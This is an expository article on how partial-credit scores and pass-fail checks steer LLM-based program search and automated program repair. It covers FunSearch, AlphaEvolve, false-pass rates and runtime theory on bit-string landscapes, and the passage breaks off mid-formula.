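# Partial-credit scores and pass-fail checks as signals for search

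## How a search uses the scores it is given

In program search, a computer proposes many possible solutions to a problem, scores each one, and then tries variations of those that scored well. Computer scientists have done this for decades with genetic programming, which creates new programs through random edits. Since the early 2020s, researchers have increasingly used large language models (LLMs) to make the edits. LLMs have learned the common patterns of human code, so they propose more sensible changes. Such searches have produced record-breaking mathematical constructions, a scheduling rule for Google's data centres and faster code for AI chips.

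A candidate is a program, prompt or mathematical construction that comes up during a search. The generator that proposes candidates is an LLM or, in older systems, random mutation. The evaluator is the code or model that runs or reads a candidate and returns a score. The score is a search-time signal when it determines which candidates the search builds on. Some evaluators return only pass or fail, while others give partial credit for incomplete success, and the choice between them affects what the search can find.

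### The loop in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind (2023) announced in December 2023, is the easiest system to follow. Its best-known task concerns cap sets: collections of vectors with entries 0, 1 or 2 in which no three different vectors sum to zero, counting modulo 3. Mathematicians want the largest such set in each dimension. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, did not have the LLM write out the vectors. They wrote a fixed program that builds a set greedily, adding one vector at a time and skipping any that would break the rule. The search improves a single function inside it, `priority`, which ranks the vectors and so sets the order in which the greedy program tries them. The starting version ranks every vector equally. From there the loop runs like this:

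1. The system draws two earlier versions of `priority` from a database, favouring high scorers.
2. It pastes them into a prompt, the lower scorer first, and adds the empty header of a third version. The LLM writes the body.
3. The evaluator runs the new function inside the greedy program and counts the vectors in the resulting set. A candidate that crashes, runs too long or yields an invalid set gets no score, and the system discards it.
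4. The remaining candidates enter the database with their scores, and the loop starts again.

A run stops when the budget runs out or the user accepts a candidate. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used on the order of a million LLM samples for their results. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, compared with the previous record of 496, but only 4 of 140 runs reached that size.

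To favour high-scoring programs, FunSearch groups programs that score identically on every test input into clusters, then picks cluster *i* with a probability proportional to exp(*s<sub>i</sub>*/*T*), where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the cluster's score and *T* is a setting called the temperature. The ratio of two clusters' chances is therefore exp((*s<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>j</sub>*)/*T*). A cluster that scores *T* points higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to supply the next example, and clusters with equal scores are equally likely to do so. *T* falls as programs accumulate and then jumps back up, so the search alternates between favouring high scores more strongly and less strongly. Within a cluster, shorter programs are more likely to be picked.

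A search can also use scores to decide which whole populations of programs to keep. FunSearch keeps several separate groups of programs, called islands. Every four hours it deletes the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each from a top program on a surviving island. This is meant to stop the search from refining programs that lead nowhere, which is a real risk. In *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025) tried their own version of FunSearch on the eight-dimensional cap set problem. With one of their models, the best of eight short runs reached 379 vectors. Two single runs, each with fifty times the token allowance of a short run (tokens are the word fragments used to measure LLM use), reached only 370 and 349. Ellenberg and colleagues suspect that the earlier programs in the prompt tie the LLM too closely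 to its own past choices.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) keeps this loop and expands nearly every part of it. The system, FunSearch's successor at Google DeepMind, edits whole code files, uses stronger models and needs thousands of samples where FunSearch used millions. Its evaluator can return several scores at once. The prompt usually shows the LLM those scores and the earlier programs' output, whereas FunSearch's prompt showed only which program was better. Users can also have a separate LLM grade a quality that is hard to compute, such as simplicity, and either add the grade to the scores or discard candidates that fall short.

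AlphaEvolve used a carefully designed score to search for ways to multiply two matrices with as few multiplications of single numbers as possible. The evaluator ran each candidate from many random starting points and recorded the lowest multiplication count it reached and the fraction of starts that reached it. Two candidates with the same lowest count could therefore have different scores, and the search could favor the more reliable one before either broke a record. For 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that Strassen's 1969 algorithm yields.

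### Best-of-N sampling, where scores only pick a winner

The same generator and evaluator can work without a loop. In best-of-N sampling, the generator produces N candidates independently from one prompt, the evaluator scores them all, and the search returns the highest-scoring one. The scores affect only this final choice, but they matter a good deal there. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that drawing more samples makes it more likely that a correct answer is among them, but does not ensure that the selector picks it.

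Best-of-N is the natural baseline for measuring what a search gains from using scores to guide it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran a version of FunSearch that generated every program from the initial prompt, which amounts to best-of-N. On a hard construction related to cap sets, this version found the full solution in none of five runs, while the complete system found it in two of five. Five runs of each is limited evidence, but the complete system also built larger sets on average. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports a similar gap on a task built around nanoGPT, a small language-model training program. With equal numbers of samples, evolutionary search and best-of-N performed equally well in the first round, and evolutionary search was ahead from the second round onward.

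An evolutionary search uses more tokens per sample than independent sampling, because its prompts include earlier programs and grow as the run goes on. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found, over 600 logged runs, that one evolutionary proposal uses about six times as many tokens as one independent sample. They then gave both sides the same number of tokens and removed candidates that had raised their scores without doing the task. Evolution beat sampling by 5% or less on 12 of 15 pairings of task and search method. It won by 23 to 28% on the other three, which all involved the same geometry problem, placing points so that no three form a small triangle. The comparison stopped while the evolutionary runs were still improving, so it probably understates their advantage. Even so, it suggests that steering the search helps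 mainly on tasks where a good candidate can be improved many times, and that on other tasks a fresh attempt is nearly as good and uses far fewer tokens.

### Steering the search and certifying the result

A score steers when the search uses it to choose which candidates to build on. It certifies when it justifies accepting a candidate as a solution. The same score often serves both purposes. The cap set search uses the vector count to choose parents throughout the run, and a final count of 512 establishes the record because the evaluator has already confirmed that the set obeys the rule. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (Vicenzi, Christofferson and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem: divide the whole numbers from 1 to N into five classes so that no class contains two different numbers and their sum. The score was how many numbers a candidate placed.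 FunSearch reached 195, and a separate program then checked all 9,409 pairs that could have broken the rule and found no violation.

When a score covers only a sample of the cases that matter, it can guide the search, but the final result needs a separate check. AlphaEvolve sped up a piece of code for attention, a central operation in modern language models. During the search, the evaluator compared each new version with the original on random inputs. Random inputs cannot establish that code is right for every input, so human experts confirmed the final version. For the data-centre scheduling rule, a simulator fed with past workloads scored candidates during the search, and Novikov and colleagues then measured the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. These workloads served as a held-out test, which the search never sees and which shows whether a high score reflects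 real success.

Mathematics most clearly separates the score that guides a search from the check that verifies its result. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve to look for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in finite number systems built on prime numbers. They wanted a recipe that works for infinitely many primes. Because an evaluator can only try some of them, they scored each recipe by the average size of its sets over many large cases. They used these averages to find promising recipes, but a good average didn't prove that a recipe worked for the remaining primes. To prove that, they used Deep Think, an AI system that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language. In one three-dimensional case, they also used AlphaProof to rewrite the proof in a form that the proof checker Lean could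 verify. The four-dimensional proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so they checked it by hand.

A search can therefore tolerate mistakes in a steering score that would be unacceptable in a certifying score. If a steering score overrates a candidate, the search wastes part of its budget, but a later check can still reject the result.

### Strict checks and three kinds of partial credit

A strict check returns only pass or fail. Partial credit is a score that ranks candidates that all fail the strict check. The three main kinds are the share of tests a candidate passes, an approximate error (how far the output is from the right answer, or the candidate from a valid solution), and a rating from a judge, usually an LLM.

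A toy task shows how they differ. The search must find a function that returns the median of a list, which is the middle value after sorting, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. In the five tests, [5] should give 5, [3, 1, 2] should give 2, [9, 1, 2] should give 2, [1, 2, 3, 10] should give 2.5 and [1, 9] should give 5. The ratings in the last column are invented examples of what a competent judge might give.

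| What the candidate returns | Strict check | Tests passed | Average error | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first number in the list | Fail | 1 of 5 | 2.7 | 1 of 10 |
| The average of all the numbers | Fail | 3 of 5 | 0.7 | 3 of 10 |
| After sorting, the middle number, or the upper of the two middle ones | Fail | 3 of 5 | 0.9 | 8 of 10 |
| The true median | Pass | 5 of 5 | 0 | 10 of 10 |

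Under the strict check, the three faulty programs form a plateau, a region of candidates with equal scores, so a search that has only these three has no reason to build on one rather than another. The share of tests passed ranks two of them above the first but leaves those two tied. Average error breaks the tie in favour of the program that averages everything. A programmer would choose the other one, since it already sorts the list and lacks only the rule for even lengths. A judge that reads code well would also rate that program higher. All three families of score give the search more information than pass or fail does, but they would lead it to build on different programs.

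A near miss is a candidate that scores close to the maximum but fails the strict check. The sorting program in the table is a near miss by the judge's rating. An exploit is a candidate that raises the score without doing the intended task. For example, a program that simply stored the five expected answers would get full marks for tests passed and for error, and would also pass the strict check, but it would fail held-out tests.

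Many mathematical searches have no list of tests and no known right answer, so the pass-fail check is whether a result exceeds a threshold. In a search for large cap sets, for example, a valid set might pass if it has more than 496 vectors, and the size of a smaller valid set serves as partial credit.

### Training rewards and error messages

A score that steers a search could also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In FunSearch, the scores changed only the contents of the database and the prompt, and the LLM's weights stayed fixed. Search and training can give very different results on the same tasks. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) compared them on coding problems where a solution had to be correct and also run faster than a baseline. The unchanged model succeeded 53.3% of the time with a single sample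 and 99.9% of the time with the best of 16, while brief training on the test problems themselves reached only 30.6%. The 99.9% figure is an upper limit because it assumes a selector that always recognises the best sample.

Evaluators can also return text, such as an error message, a log or a written criticism. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* argues that reducing this feedback to one number discards the information about where and why an attempt failed. The text helps the generator write a better next version, but the search still needs a score or some other way to compare candidates when choosing which one to develop further. AlphaEvolve uses scores to select candidates and includes program output in the prompt. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches*, a guide for AlphaEvolve's users, also recommends passing the separate parts of a score to the LLM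 so that it can reason about trade-offs between them.

### What FunSearch needed from its scores

Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that their method, FunSearch, "currently works best" on problems with an efficient evaluator, a fixed skeleton with an isolated part to improve, and "'rich' scoring feedback quantifying the improvements (as opposed to a binary signal)". They considered theorem proving outside this scope because they saw no clear way to give an unfinished proof a rich enough score. They included MAX-SAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false to satisfy as many logical conditions as possible, where the score is the number of conditions satisfied.

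The wording describes where the method did well but does not imply that a graded score is indispensable. Romera-Paredes and colleagues did not test that directly. They ran experiments without the skeleton, the evolution, the islands and the second program in the prompt, but never replaced the graded score with pass or fail. Georgiev and colleagues later found, similarly, that AlphaEvolve excels when the score is smooth enough to improve step by step and sometimes struggles otherwise. Google Cloud also advises users always to prefer a dense signal to a sparse one. These judgements all come from Google's teams and their collaborators, working with two closely related systems, so they are weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

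To follow the advice, the user also has to devise a score. Georgiev and colleagues, whose team included experts in the relevant mathematics, usually set up a problem in a few hours or less. But the scientists studied in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

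## What a pass-fail check tells a search, and when it is enough

### How much one verdict is worth

Suppose a generator produces correct candidates at a fixed rate *p*, and a pass-fail check recognises them without error. If *p* is 0.001, anyone could predict failure before running the check and be right 999 times out of 1,000, so a failure adds almost no information.

Information theory measures news in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and an outcome with probability *q* carries −log₂ *q* bits. At a hit rate of 0.001, a pass carries about 10 bits and a failure about 0.0014. Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average information per check:

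H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

If one candidate in a thousand is correct, a pass-fail check gives an average of about 0.011 bits of information, so a thousand checks give about 11 bits in total. A pass-fail check averages at most 1 bit, when half the candidates are correct. The number of tests passed out of 100 has 101 possible values and could carry up to 6.7 bits, but the extra information helps only if it guides the search towards better candidates.

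The same hit rate, *p*, determines how many samples a search needs. The chance that *n* independent candidates all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is about 2,995 candidates for a hit rate of 0.001. Because ln 0.05 is close to −3, *n* is roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small.

| Hit rate | Average bits per check | Average samples to first success | Samples for a 95% chance of success |
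|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 10 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 100 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0015 | 10,000 | 29,956 |

### Why a better generator can replace steering

A search that has only a strict check, and no correct candidate yet, can do little better than keep sampling. Whether that is enough depends on the generator's hit rate. If a stronger model raises the rate from 0.001 to 0.1, the search needs 29 samples instead of 2,995 for a 95% chance of success, and nobody has to design a partial-credit score. The unchanged coding model in *Surprisal-Guided Selection* already had a high enough hit rate, with 53.3% of its single samples succeeding. If every problem had that hit rate, four samples would give a 95% chance of success.

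The logs that Oved and colleagues collected give a rough estimate of when independent sampling is a better choice than a guided search. An evolutionary run of 200 proposals used about 4.9 million tokens on average, while an independent sample used between 4,100 and 6,000. At 5,000 tokens each, about 970 samples use as many tokens as one run. That many samples have at least a 95% chance of success if the hit rate is at least 0.3%. Above that rate, a guided run using the same number of tokens would have to succeed more than 95% of the time to be the better choice. The token counts will differ on other tasks, but the calculation is easy to redo.

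The prompt also changes the hit rate. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) used ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, to pack 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. With the system's usual prompt, which includes expert hints about good arrangements, all three runs reached the best value that ShinkaEvolve's developers had reported. With a prompt that gave little beyond the problem, one run in three reached it.

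A hit rate applies to a single task, and an average over many tasks can mislead. Suppose a model always solves one of ten tasks and never solves the other nine. Its average hit rate is 10%, for which the table lists a 95% chance of success from 29 samples, but no number of samples would solve the other nine tasks. Those tasks need a different generator or prompt, or a score that rewards partial progress.

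### Stopping at the first failed test

A pass-fail check can stop at the first failed test, but counting how many tests a candidate passes requires running them all. Suppose there are 100 tests and a faulty candidate has an even chance of failing each one, independently of the others. The pass-fail check always runs the first test, runs the second half the time and the third a quarter of the time. On average, it runs 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or about 2 tests instead of 100, so it can check about 50 times as many faulty candidates in the same computing time.

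Stopping at the first failure saves fewer runs as candidates improve, so candidates that almost pass take the most runs to reject. If a candidate passes each of 100 tests independently with probability *q*, the average number of runs is (1 − *q*<sup>100</sup>)/(1 − *q*), which is 10 when *q* is 0.9 and 63 when *q* is 0.99.

Tests in real software do not fail independently either, and their order matters. If a candidate fails only one test out of 100, an evaluator that runs them in random order needs about 50 tests on average to find the failure, but only one if it starts with the right test. In *Efficient Automated Program Repair through Fault-Recorded Testing Prioritization*, Qi, Mao and Lei (2013) used the faults that tests had exposed earlier in a search to decide which tests to run first. They compared their tool with GenProg, which repairs bugs by evolving patches. On 16 real bugs in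 five programs, their tool succeeded at least as often, and on 15 of them it ran far fewer tests.

An evaluator can estimate a partial-credit score without running all 100 tests. GenProg, as described in *Current challenges in automatic software repair* (Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer, 2013), scores each patch on all the tests that the original program failed and a random sample of those it passed. It runs the full set only on the patches that do best. The sampling makes scores noisy, so the search has to evaluate more patches, but Le Goues and colleagues found that running fewer tests per patch more than made up for this.

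Another way to save time is to drop tests that the edits cannot affect. Yuan and Banzhaf (2017) did this in *ARJA*, named after their repair system for Java, and cut a mathematics library's tests from 5,246 to 118. One evaluation then took 3.4 seconds instead of 210, and every patch that passed the smaller set also passed the full one. A strict check can also skip these tests, but the example shows that its speed advantage over a well-designed count can be much less than fiftyfold.

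### Random search against GenProg

Program repair provides an early test of whether scores help a search at all. GenProg starts from a program that fails at least one test. Each candidate repair is a list of edits, each of which deletes a statement, or inserts or replaces one using code from elsewhere in the same program. A candidate's score is the number of tests it passes, with extra weight on those the original program failed. To produce new candidates, GenProg exchanges parts of the edit lists of high-scoring candidates and adds random edits, so that two partial repairs might combine into a complete one.

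In 2014, Qi, Mao and colleagues built RSRepair, which generates random patches the way GenProg generates its first ones but never builds on them. On 24 real bugs in seven programs, RSRepair beat GenProg on 23, needing fewer patches and fewer test runs. Early stopping could explain why it needed fewer test runs, but not why it needed fewer patches. Qi, Mao and colleagues concluded that anyone proposing an optimisation method for repair should compare it with random search.

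The 23-to-1 result is weaker evidence against partial credit than it appears, because GenProg had very little partial credit to use. A different group, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), pointed this out in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. Most of the bugs in GenProg's benchmark came with only one failing test. For those bugs, the broken program was already one test short of the maximum score, so GenProg had no intermediate scores to guide its search toward a full repair. The comparison was also limited to bugs that GenProg had reportedly repaired, with all 24 drawn from a set of 55.

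Yuan and Banzhaf tested searches using a score that does have intermediate steps. They used 13 artificial bugs, each with two to eight failing tests, and ran every method 30 times per bug. Their guided search found a patch that passed all the tests in 292 of 390 runs. A random version, which drew every patch afresh with no selection, succeeded in 40. The gap was widest on the four bugs that needed at least three edits, where the guided search succeeded in 86 of 120 runs and the random search in none. On one of the two bugs that needed the fewest edits, the random search did slightly better, with 19 successes to 17.

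ARJA's search also favours short patches, so the test score may not explain all of its success. When Yuan and Banzhaf guided the search by the weighted test score alone, it still succeeded in 203 of 390 runs. They also repeated the comparison between GenProg and RSRepair on the 11 bugs that needed several edits. GenProg succeeded in 110 of 330 runs and RSRepair in 7.

Guided search mostly loses its advantage on real bugs. Yuan and Banzhaf ran each system once on 224 bugs from Java projects. RSRepair, which searches at random, found a passing patch for 44, GenProg for 36 and ARJA for 59. Of RSRepair's 44 patches, 41 consisted of a single edit. The artificial bugs favour guided search because Yuan and Banzhaf made sure the code needed for each repair was available, and ARJA is their own system. Even so, the two sets of results are consistent. Random search with a pass-fail check does well when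 one edit is enough, but a partial-credit score is worth the extra computation when a repair takes several edits and the tests reward some of them separately.

### Independent sampling against evolutionary search

Blind sampling compares better with guided search when an LLM is the generator than it did with random edits in 2014. In Oved and colleagues' equal-token comparison, evolution usually won by only a few per cent.

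All five tasks use graded scores. Three of the scores measure how well a program runs a computer system: the useful work done by a server for language models, the cost of broadcasting data between sites, and the rate at which a database completes transactions. The other two measure the sum of circle radii in a packing and the size of the smallest triangle formed by a set of points. Even independent sampling needs a graded score for its final choice, since a validity check could not have picked the best of thousands of valid programs. A pass-fail check would be enough only if the user set a score threshold in advance and sampling could reach it.

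Drawing more samples also eventually brings little improvement. The last doubling did not improve the best result on circle packing, and improved it by about 1.4% on the triangle problem and 3.6% on the broadcasting task. The size of evolution's advantage depends on the model as well as the task. Most of the experiments used gpt-5-mini. When Oved and colleagues repeated the three systems tasks with gemini-2.5-flash, evolution won by 6 to 59%, and by 30% on average. On the broadcasting task, its lead grew from at most 5% to more than 50%. A user who changes models may therefore have to recheck whether steering is worth the tokens.

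Gideoni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. Independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve on two problems and beat it on two. Their second method shows the LLM a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, whatever their scores, and asks for new ones. During the search, it uses a pass-fail check on whether each program ran, and it uses the graded score only to pick the winner. This method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems.

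On the triangle problem, where the goal is to make the smallest triangle as large as possible, independent sampling reached 0.0334, ShinkaEvolve 0.0356 and the method with random examples 0.0365. Seeing earlier programs may have helped here, but choosing the best-scoring ones brought no visible benefit. This interpretation is based on one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), a companion paper by Oved and colleagues, criticises the common practice of ranking methods from one to three runs at a single budget.

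The formulation of the problem mattered more than the choice of method. On an uncertainty inequality problem, where lower values are better, all three methods reached 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated it to be easier to optimise and to allow a wider class of functions, all three reached 0.3482.

*TurboEvolve* (2026) reports a result in favour of evolution on an uncertainty-inequality task. With about 4 million tokens for each method, the TurboEvolve system averaged 0.330, while a control that requested candidates in separate, independent calls averaged 0.353. However, the control evaluated only about 173 programs, compared with TurboEvolve's 800. Each of the control's programs used roughly 23,000 tokens, about four to six times as many as an independent sample in Oved and colleagues' experiments. Independent sampling competes by making many attempts that each use few tokens,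 which this control could not do.

### False passes and base rates

So far we have assumed that the strict check makes no mistakes, but a real one can reject a correct candidate or accept a faulty one. A wrong rejection means the search needs some extra samples. A false pass is more serious because it can end the search with a wrong answer.

Even a small false-pass rate does great damage when correct candidates are rare. Take 100,000 candidates with a hit rate of 0.001, and a check that accepts every correct candidate and 1% of the faulty ones. It accepts all 100 correct candidates along with 999 of the 99,900 faulty ones. Only 100 of the 1,099 accepted candidates, about 9%, are correct. In general, if *f* is the false-pass rate, the share of accepted candidates that are correct is

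*p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Sampling more candidates doesn't change the share of accepted candidates that are correct, only how soon the search stops. A search that stops at its first pass would need 1,000 candidates on average with a perfect check, but with this one it stops after about 91, usually on a faulty candidate. For 95% of accepted candidates to be correct at this hit rate, the check could pass no more than about one faulty candidate in 19,000. With a better generator, one with a hit rate of 0.1, the same 1% false-pass rate would leave about 92% of accepted candidates correct. Adding a second check with a 1% false-pass rate would raise the share from 9% to 91% if the two checks made their mistakes independently, which isn't the case for two sets of tests that both omit empty lists.

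In program repair, weak tests have let wrong patches pass. Qi, Long and colleagues examined the patches behind the results for GenProg and RSRepair and found that some of the tests checked only whether the program exited normally, whatever its output. For 14 of RSRepair's 24 bugs, none of the patches they examined produced the right output even on the inputs in the test suite. RSRepair correctly repaired 2 of its 24 bugs, and GenProg 2 of 105. When the researchers corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the faulty patches and ran GenProg again on those bugs, it found no patches.

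GenProg may have had almost no correct patches to find. Another repair project's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but only 3 of those patches were in GenProg's search space. When a search space contains no correct patch, the hit rate is zero, so any patch that passes the check is incorrect.

These findings also show that the comparison RSRepair won largely measured how quickly each search found a patch that a weak check would accept. Of the 44 RSRepair patches that gave the right output on the test inputs, 37 amounted to a single deletion of some part of the program's behaviour, and random edits find deletions easily.

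The problem appeared on more than one benchmark. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) reports that a manual check of 84 patches for real Java bugs confirmed correct repairs for only 9 bugs. ARJA did better, but Yuan and Banzhaf could confirm a correct patch for only 18 of the 59 bugs for which it found a passing one. They left out some patches they lacked the knowledge to judge, so the true number may be higher.

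### The ceiling on resampling

If a search resamples until something passes, its accuracy cannot exceed the share of passing candidates that are correct. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that this limit can keep a weak model from matching a strong one by making many attempts. If 80% of the weak model's passing programs are correct, and the strong model is correct on its first attempt 85% of the time, the weak model cannot catch up by resampling, even with unlimited computing power.

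Stroebl and colleagues measured how often this happens on two sets of simple programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the pass-fail check and much larger sets of hidden tests as a proxy for correctness. On HumanEval they drew at least 200 programs per task from each model. Weaker models produced false passes at higher rates, and several could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o however many times they were resampled. These results show that the false-pass rate depends on the model as well as the check, whereas the calculation in the previous section treated it as a property of the check. A weak model produces fewer correct programs and more wrong ones that pass.

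The mistakes were ordinary. One task asks for the positive numbers in a list, and a faulty program turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making if computing is free but a false pass does harm. They gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false pass a penalty between 0 and 8. At a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, and at high enough penalties it was zero. Later attempts are riskier because a model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, leaving mostly hard ones, where a pass is more likely to be false. False passes rose steeply with more attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models,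 a difference Stroebl and colleagues could not explain.

The ceiling follows from arithmetic, but its height has to be measured. Tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect, and the experiments covered only short programs by models from 2024 or earlier. The ceiling also applies only to a search that accepts a passing program without changing it. Stroebl and colleagues did not test whether refining a program after it passed would help. A sound proof checker avoids the problem because it never accepts an invalid proof, so more attempts can only help.

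The 2026 audit by Oved and colleagues shows false passes in longer searches with newer models. The scores were graded, but the evaluators still had to determine which programs were valid, and some evaluators accepted programs that skipped most of the task. In 22 of 120 runs on the language-model server task, the top-scoring program failed a check on how much of the work it had done. Oved and colleagues found no such program in the 120 runs each on circle packing and the triangle problem, where the evaluator verifies the submitted construction itself.

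## Flat, stepped and misleading score landscapes

Partial credit helped most with repairs that took several edits. Computer scientists explain such differences using a score landscape. Each candidate is a place on a map, its score is the height there, and its neighbours are the candidates that the generator can reach with one edit. Building on high-scoring candidates moves the search uphill, which works well if scores rise towards a solution.

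The landscape depends on the generator as well as the score. Renaming a function requires changing its definition and every call to it. A generator that changes one word at a time has to pass through a series of broken programs to do this, but one that rewrites whole files can do it in one edit, which makes the renamed program a direct neighbour of the original.

Theorists mostly study much simpler candidates, strings of bits, because they can then calculate how long a search takes.

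### A score that counts correct bits

The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm is a simple way to search for a hidden target of *n* bits. It keeps one string at a time. At each step it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/*n*, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy scores at least as well. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (Doerr, 2020) collects the classical results on how many candidates this algorithm needs on average.

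The friendliest score, known as OneMax, counts the correct bits. According to *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (2017), no other score with a single best string is easier for this algorithm. If *i* bits are still wrong, the chance that a copy corrects exactly one of them and changes nothing else is about *i*/(*en*), where *e* is about 2.718. The search therefore waits about *en*/*i* steps for its next improvement. Adding up the waits, from *n* wrong bits down to one, gives

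*en*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) ≈ *en* ln *n*

For 100 bits this comes to about 1,250 candidates, out of 2<sup>100</sup> possible strings. Mühlenbein published the upper bound in 1992, and later proofs showed that it is exact apart from smaller terms. Copies with several flipped bits contribute almost nothing to this progress. Doerr concludes that larger edits mainly help a search leave a local optimum, where every small edit lowers the score.

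### A needle in a haystack

A strict check scores the target 1 and every other string 0. Theorists call this the needle problem. All the other strings form one plateau, where each copy ties with its original, so the algorithm keeps the copy and wanders at random. *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (2023) points out that this is the same as running the algorithm without selection.

Garnier, Kallel and Schoenauer proved in 1999 that the algorithm needs about 1.58 × 2<sup>*n*</sup> candidates to find the needle, or 1.66 million for 20 bits. Trying the strings in random order without repeats takes (2<sup>*n*</sup> + 1)/2 attempts on average, or about 524,000 for 20 bits. No search that uses only scores can beat that average on this problem. The algorithm is slower because it keeps no record of what it has tried, and more than a third of its copies are identical to the original.

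Scores on a plateau also fail to guide a search that uses an LLM as its generator. If every program on an island failed every test, FunSearch could choose among them only by length.

### A score that leads away from the target

A trap function gives the target the highest score, *n* + 1, but gives every other string one point for each wrong bit. A search that follows the score therefore flips correct bits to wrong ones until every bit is wrong and the score is *n*. The algorithm then rejects any copy with only some bits correct, because it scores lower. It can improve only by flipping all *n* bits in a single step, which has a probability of 1/*n*<sup>*n*</sup>. Droste, Jansen and Wegener showed in 2002 that the expected search time on a trap is of the order of *n*<sup>*n*</sup>, and that no function on bit strings takes this algorithm longer than *n*<sup>*n*</sup>.

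| Score | Candidates needed, approximately | 10 bits | 20 bits | 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of correct bits | *en* ln *n* | 63 | 160 | 1,250 |
| Needle | 1.58 × 2<sup>*n*</sup> | 1,600 | 1.7 million | 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Trap | *n*<sup>*n*</sup> | 10 billion | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>200</sup> |

Partial credit can therefore be worse than none. On 20 bits, the algorithm takes about 10<sup>20</sup> times as long on the trap as on the needle, and the two differ only in that the trap gives partial credit. The median task in the first section is a mild example, since the program further from the answer had the lower average error.

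Two changes to the search limit the damage from traps. One is to ignore the score and list the strings in random order. Lehre and Witt (2012), in *Black-Box Search by Unbiased Variation*, give (2<sup>*n*</sup> + 1)/2 as the best possible average for both traps and needles. That figure applies when the target could be anywhere, so that the false slope gives no information about it. The other change is to vary the size of the edits. Doerr describes a version of the algorithm that usually flips a few bits but sometimes many. Its search time on any function is at most about 2<sup>*n*</sup> multiplied by a power of *n*, so it takes not much longer on a trap than on a needle.

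Random errors in a score do less harm than a consistent false slope. Doerr studied scores that never fall when a bit becomes correct, and let the evaluator return a wrong score at random, even most of the time. The simple algorithm still found the target in time that grows no faster than *C*<sup>*n*</sup> for some constant *C*, which can be very slow but is far below *n*<sup>*n*</sup>.

Small traps do far less harm than one large trap. *Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm (GOMEA)* (2024) bounds the expected search time for strings made of *m* separate traps of *k* bits each. The search first gets stuck in most of the traps, then has to flip a whole block of *k* bits to escape each one. The expected time is at most of the order of (*mk*)<sup>*k*</sup> ln *m*. For 100 bits in 20 blocks of five, that is about 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> candidates, compared with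 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> for a needle of the same length. Partial credit within each block is misleading, but the total score is still far better than no partial credit because it shows when the search has solved a block.

A search can also make quick progress to a high score and then stall, as happens with some mathematical near misses. A jump function, for example, counts correct bits until only *k* are wrong, and then drops, so the search has to correct the last *k* bits in one step. The expected time is of the order of *n*<sup>*k*</sup>. For 100 bits and *k* = 3, that is about a million candidates, compared with 1,250 without the drop.

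### Coupling width

Many landscapes lie between the counting score and the needle. In these, the score doesn't change when the search corrects one part of a candidate, and rises only when several parts are right together. In the preprint *The program is still there*, Silva (2026) measures this with coupling width (κ, kappa), the largest number of parts of a candidate that must change together before the score changes.

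Silva studies programs that generate a given sequence of numbers. Each program has a fixed structure with fields to fill in, such as which operation to perform or which register (memory slot) to read, and each field has *d* possible values. The score is the number of terms the program reproduces correctly. The search starts from a poor candidate called the baseline. A set of fields is coupled if changing only some of them never alters the score, but at least one way of changing them all raises it. The coupling width is the size of the largest coupled set.

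In the worst case, a search that learns only through scores has to try a number of candidates of the order of

(*d* − 1)<sup>κ</sup> / *m*

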